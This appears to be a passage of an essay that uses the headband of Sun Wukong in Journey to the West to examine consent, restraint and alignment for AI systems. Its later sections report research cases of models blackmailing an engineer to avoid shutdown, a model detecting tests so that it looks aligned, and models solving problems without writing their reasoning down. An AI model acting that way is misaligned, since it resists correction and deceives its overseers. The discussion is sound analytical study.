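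Sun Wukong first agrees to the journey while trapped under a mountain, when his release depends on his answer. That promise alone would not count for much. But in 5000yan's text of chapter 14, he bows to the monk four times after he is free and starts packing the luggage, although nobody there could stop him from leaving. He chooses freely again when he returns from the Dragon King's palace.

Sun Wukong agrees to wear a cap that the monk has described falsely, but he never agrees to the band. The promises he makes once the headache starts show mainly that he wants it to stop, and he breaks the first almost immediately.

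The deception is hard to defend because Wukong had already come back. The Buddha meant the bands for monsters who refused to be persuaded, and persuasion had just worked. Guanyin could have thrown the band onto his head by force instead, as she later does with the bear and Red Boy. Force would also have overridden his will, but it would not have exploited his trust in his master. The bait works because he wants to be able to recite scripture, a wish a monk should welcome in a disciple.

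The case for using the band starts with the six men Sun Wukong has killed. He has also told the monk that he killed more people than he could count when he was a demon king. He has just walked out over a scolding, and if he did so again near a village, he might kill people who never consented to that risk. He would be unlikely to accept the band if he knew what it did, so waiting for his consent would mean leaving him unrestrained. The mission matters too, since the scriptures are supposed to benefit everyone in China. Sun Wukong's attack on the monk is weaker evidence of danger, because it comes after the monk has tricked and hurt him.

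These arguments justify restraining Sun Wukong better than they justify lying to him. Courts restrain violent people without their consent, but they tell a prisoner what the sentence is and usually when it ends. The monk doesn't tell Sun Wukong what the headband does, and he can't tell him when it will come off because he doesn't know himself.

### No loosening spell

In chapter 27, after Sun Wukong strikes at the White Bone Spirit a second time, the monk orders him to leave. Sun Wukong says that he once ruled his demons in a crown of purple gold and cannot face them with this ring on his head. He asks the monk to recite the loosening spell and put the band on someone else. The monk is astonished to realize that Guanyin taught him only the tightening spell. Sun Wukong replies that the monk had better take him along, then, and the monk gives in. After the third blow, the monk banishes him,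 and he goes home still wearing the band.

So the monk can stop the pain at any moment but cannot end the restraint, even when he no longer wants Sun Wukong's services.

The band comes off fourteen years after Tang Sanzang left China. In chapter 100 the Buddha gives each pilgrim a new rank and makes Sun Wukong a Buddha, praising him for promoting good, defeating demons and staying constant throughout. In 5000yan's *The Journey Returns to the Eastern Land; The Five Sages Attain Buddhahood*, Sun Wukong at once asks Tang Sanzang to recite the loosening spell and smash the band, so that Guanyin can't torment anyone else with it. Tang Sanzang answers that they used it because Sun Wukong was hard to control, and that it has disappeared naturally now that he is a Buddha. Sun Wukong feels his head and finds it gone.

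### Did the band reform him?

Xie Zhaozhe and Hsieh both credit the band with changing Sun Wukong. Journey to the West Research similarly interprets the band's disappearance as a sign that he has learned self-control.

Another reading is that the band only kept him on the road until the journey changed him. 李豐楙 (Li Fengmao, 2019), in *魔、精把關*, also emphasizes the journey, interpreting the ordeals as trials that Guanyin designed, with demons guarding each stage. He observes that some of the demons go on with religious practice after their defeat. Lai, in *From Protean Ape to Handsome Saint*, traces part of the Monkey King's background to an older myth without a headband, in which Buddhist missionaries convert a forest-dweller, who becomes a saint and protects his new faith.

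The plot supports the second reading better. The killings in chapter 56 contradict Xie's claim that one spell tamed Sun Wukong for life. In the last chapter all three disciples are calm, and even Pigsy has stopped clamoring for food. The narrator explains that their spiritual work is complete. Pigsy never wore a band, and neither did the reformed man-eater or the dragon. But they were far less dangerous than Sun Wukong, so their example doesn't show that he could have managed without one.

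In chapter 31, Sun Wukong returns from banishment to help the monk, who cannot recite the spell because a demon has turned him into a tiger. On the way, Sun Wukong stops to bathe in the sea because his master likes cleanliness. Fear of the headache does not explain this. Pride explains some of it, since Pigsy persuades him to return partly by claiming that the demon had insulted him. But Sun Wukong had massacred hunters during the same banishment, so affection for his master had not made him safe for strangers.

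The band may still have been necessary. Without it, Wukong might have left for good after a later scolding, and then the journey could not have changed him. But the Buddha doesn't mention the band when he lists Wukong's merits, and the monk describes it only as a way of controlling Wukong.

劉瓊云 (Liu Qiongyun, 2010) argues in *聖教與戲言* that religious teaching and joking depend on each other in the ending, and that the jokes give the doctrine new meanings. This is a reason not to take any moral from the ending too solemnly. In the same chapter, the monk tells the emperor that the Buddha's attendants gave him blank scrolls until he paid them with his begging bowl. Sun Wukong's first wish as a Buddha is to smash the headband, which was a gift from the Buddha. Its disappearance is a joke as well as the completion of a lesson about self-control.

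### Whether an AI can be wronged

The complaint about the cap depends on Sun Wukong having a will and interests of his own. People disagree about whether an AI system could have them.

In *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, Mossakowski and Grass (2026) argue that developers should prepare now for the possibility that AI becomes a subject. They define a subject as something that, among other things, acts on its own intentions, understands that others have beliefs, reasons about norms and knows its own mental states directly. They accept that nobody can verify the last of these from outside. They propose giving an AI more protection the more clearly it shows a personality, and gradually reducing human control, as parents do with a child.

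Google took the opposite position in 2022, by their account. Its employee Blake Lemoine published a conversation with the company's language model LaMDA because he thought the model was developing a personality that deserved protection. Google regarded the model as its property and fired him for revealing company secrets. If Google was right, restricting or deceiving a model does not wrong it, though deceiving it could still be unwise.

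Mossakowski and Grass also warn that permanent control could provoke the rebellion it is meant to prevent. In Chapter 14, for example, Sun Wukong raises his staff against the monk only after the monk has used the spell on him. But the spell also stops that attack. Their argument therefore depends partly on whether an AI, unlike Sun Wukong, could escape its restraints.

Asking an AI for consent raises a further difficulty. Sun Wukong was a king with centuries of history before anyone put a band on him, so his wishes clearly existed before the restraint, but a model's dispositions come from its training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the principles they were supposed to follow, before the usual training on examples of good behavior. Two models trained on identical examples could still adopt different values, depending on which documents they were trained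 on first.

A developer could therefore train a model to approve of its restrictions and then ask whether it approves, but its answer would be weak evidence of whether the restrictions were fair. Asking before this training doesn't help, because a model that has only learned to predict human writing doesn't have a more settled view of its own either. Children don't choose their upbringing, but they can grow up to reject it, and their parents usually can't edit the values they would judge it by.

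### Teaching reasons

The headband is a purely external restraint, one that holds a system back whatever its goals are. AI developers also work on alignment, or making a system's own goals and conduct match what people intend or value. A perfectly aligned system would not need such a restraint.

Anthropic researchers had found that AI models sometimes misbehaved in fictional scenarios that tempted them to, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used older Claude models to find out what kind of training would prevent this. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations much like those in the test reduced the rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the AI in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, and to about 1% with a larger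 set of such examples.

They got the same improvement from a set less than a twentieth of that size, in which a user has an ethical dilemma and the AI, facing no temptation itself, gives thoughtful advice. The resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of behavior than the models trained on imitations of the test. The improvement depended heavily on the quality of the advice. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate went back up to 19%.

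Sun Wukong can learn from a headache that he has displeased the monk, but not why it was wrong to kill the robbers. The monk explains why at some length in chapter 14, and Sun Wukong responds by leaving. Training a model on reasons is more powerful than lecturing it, because training changes the model's dispositions instead of leaving it free to ignore them.

Researchers don't yet know how far those changes carry over to new situations. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs behaving well reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment, and that improvements of this kind lasted through later training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested a similar technique and reports that training a model on documents about well-behaved AIs, rather than badly behaved ones, made no substantial difference in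 realistic tests of chat and agent tasks. The two teams used different models and tests, so both results could be right.

Even Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, is cautious about alignment training. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that this training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. For example, after Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on imitations of the blackmail test, the model almost stopped blackmailing, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than later models did.

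### Critics of one-way alignment

Some Chinese scholars object to the goal as well as the methods. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm*, describe value alignment as a kind of taming (驯化) in which values flow only from people to machines. They worry about "reverse value alignment", in which the flow reverses without anyone noticing. People who rely on AI begin to phrase their questions the way a machine would, then to think that way, and finally to treat whatever can't be computed as unimportant.

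They draw on earlier Chinese critics. Wu Jing has argued that the debate about values stays at the boundary between humans and machines and never examines humans themselves. The headband has this flaw, because it can correct Sun Wukong but not the monk's bad judgment. Xia Yonghong proposes "value symbiosis" (价值共生) in place of alignment.

Sun and Wang want people to treat humans and AI as subjects of equal standing, at least conceptually, since they accept that today's AI is at most a "quasi-subject". They also want every AI to have a limited life. Its performance would decline until it stopped working, and developers would cap its abilities, computing resources and influence on society.

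These two proposals fit together badly. A subject of equal standing would have at least as good a reason to object to built-in decline as Sun Wukong has to the band. If AI is not a subject, limiting its life raises no such problem, but then the equal standing is only a figure of speech. Their account of reverse alignment is more persuasive, although they support it with philosophical argument rather than measurements of how people's values have changed.

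### When to loosen a restraint

Sun and Wang want an AI's powers to shrink as it ages, while Mossakowski and Grass want its freedom to grow. Reducing control safely requires evidence that the system can be trusted, but an AI has no headband that visibly disappears when it becomes trustworthy.

Signs that an AI is a subject would not be enough to justify removing the headband. Mossakowski and Grass suggest looking for abilities such as handling ethical dilemmas that training did not cover. Such abilities might show that an AI deserves consideration, but a subject can still be dangerous, as Sun Wukong is when he kills the robbers.

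Good test results are also weak evidence. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, an interpretability researcher says Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to be 0% misaligned in Anthropic's tests because it had detected that it was being tested. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on the test can hide misalignment from developers without removing much of it. Similarly, a long record of good behavior under monitoring mostly shows how the system behaves when monitored. The monk could have watched Sun Wukong behave well for years with the band on and still not known what he would do without it.

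Better evidence would come from situations that developers had not used in training and that the model did not recognize as tests. Developers would also want to know why the model behaved well. They can read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. His team is therefore working on tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

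None of this would make a developer as certain as the monk is in chapter 100, when the Buddha has just vouched for Sun Wukong. Developers therefore have a reason to loosen restraints in stages, beginning with permissions whose misuse people could detect and undo. A company that lets an AI agent send emails without approval can require approval again if the agent misuses that permission, but it cannot take back copies of a model's weights once it has published them.
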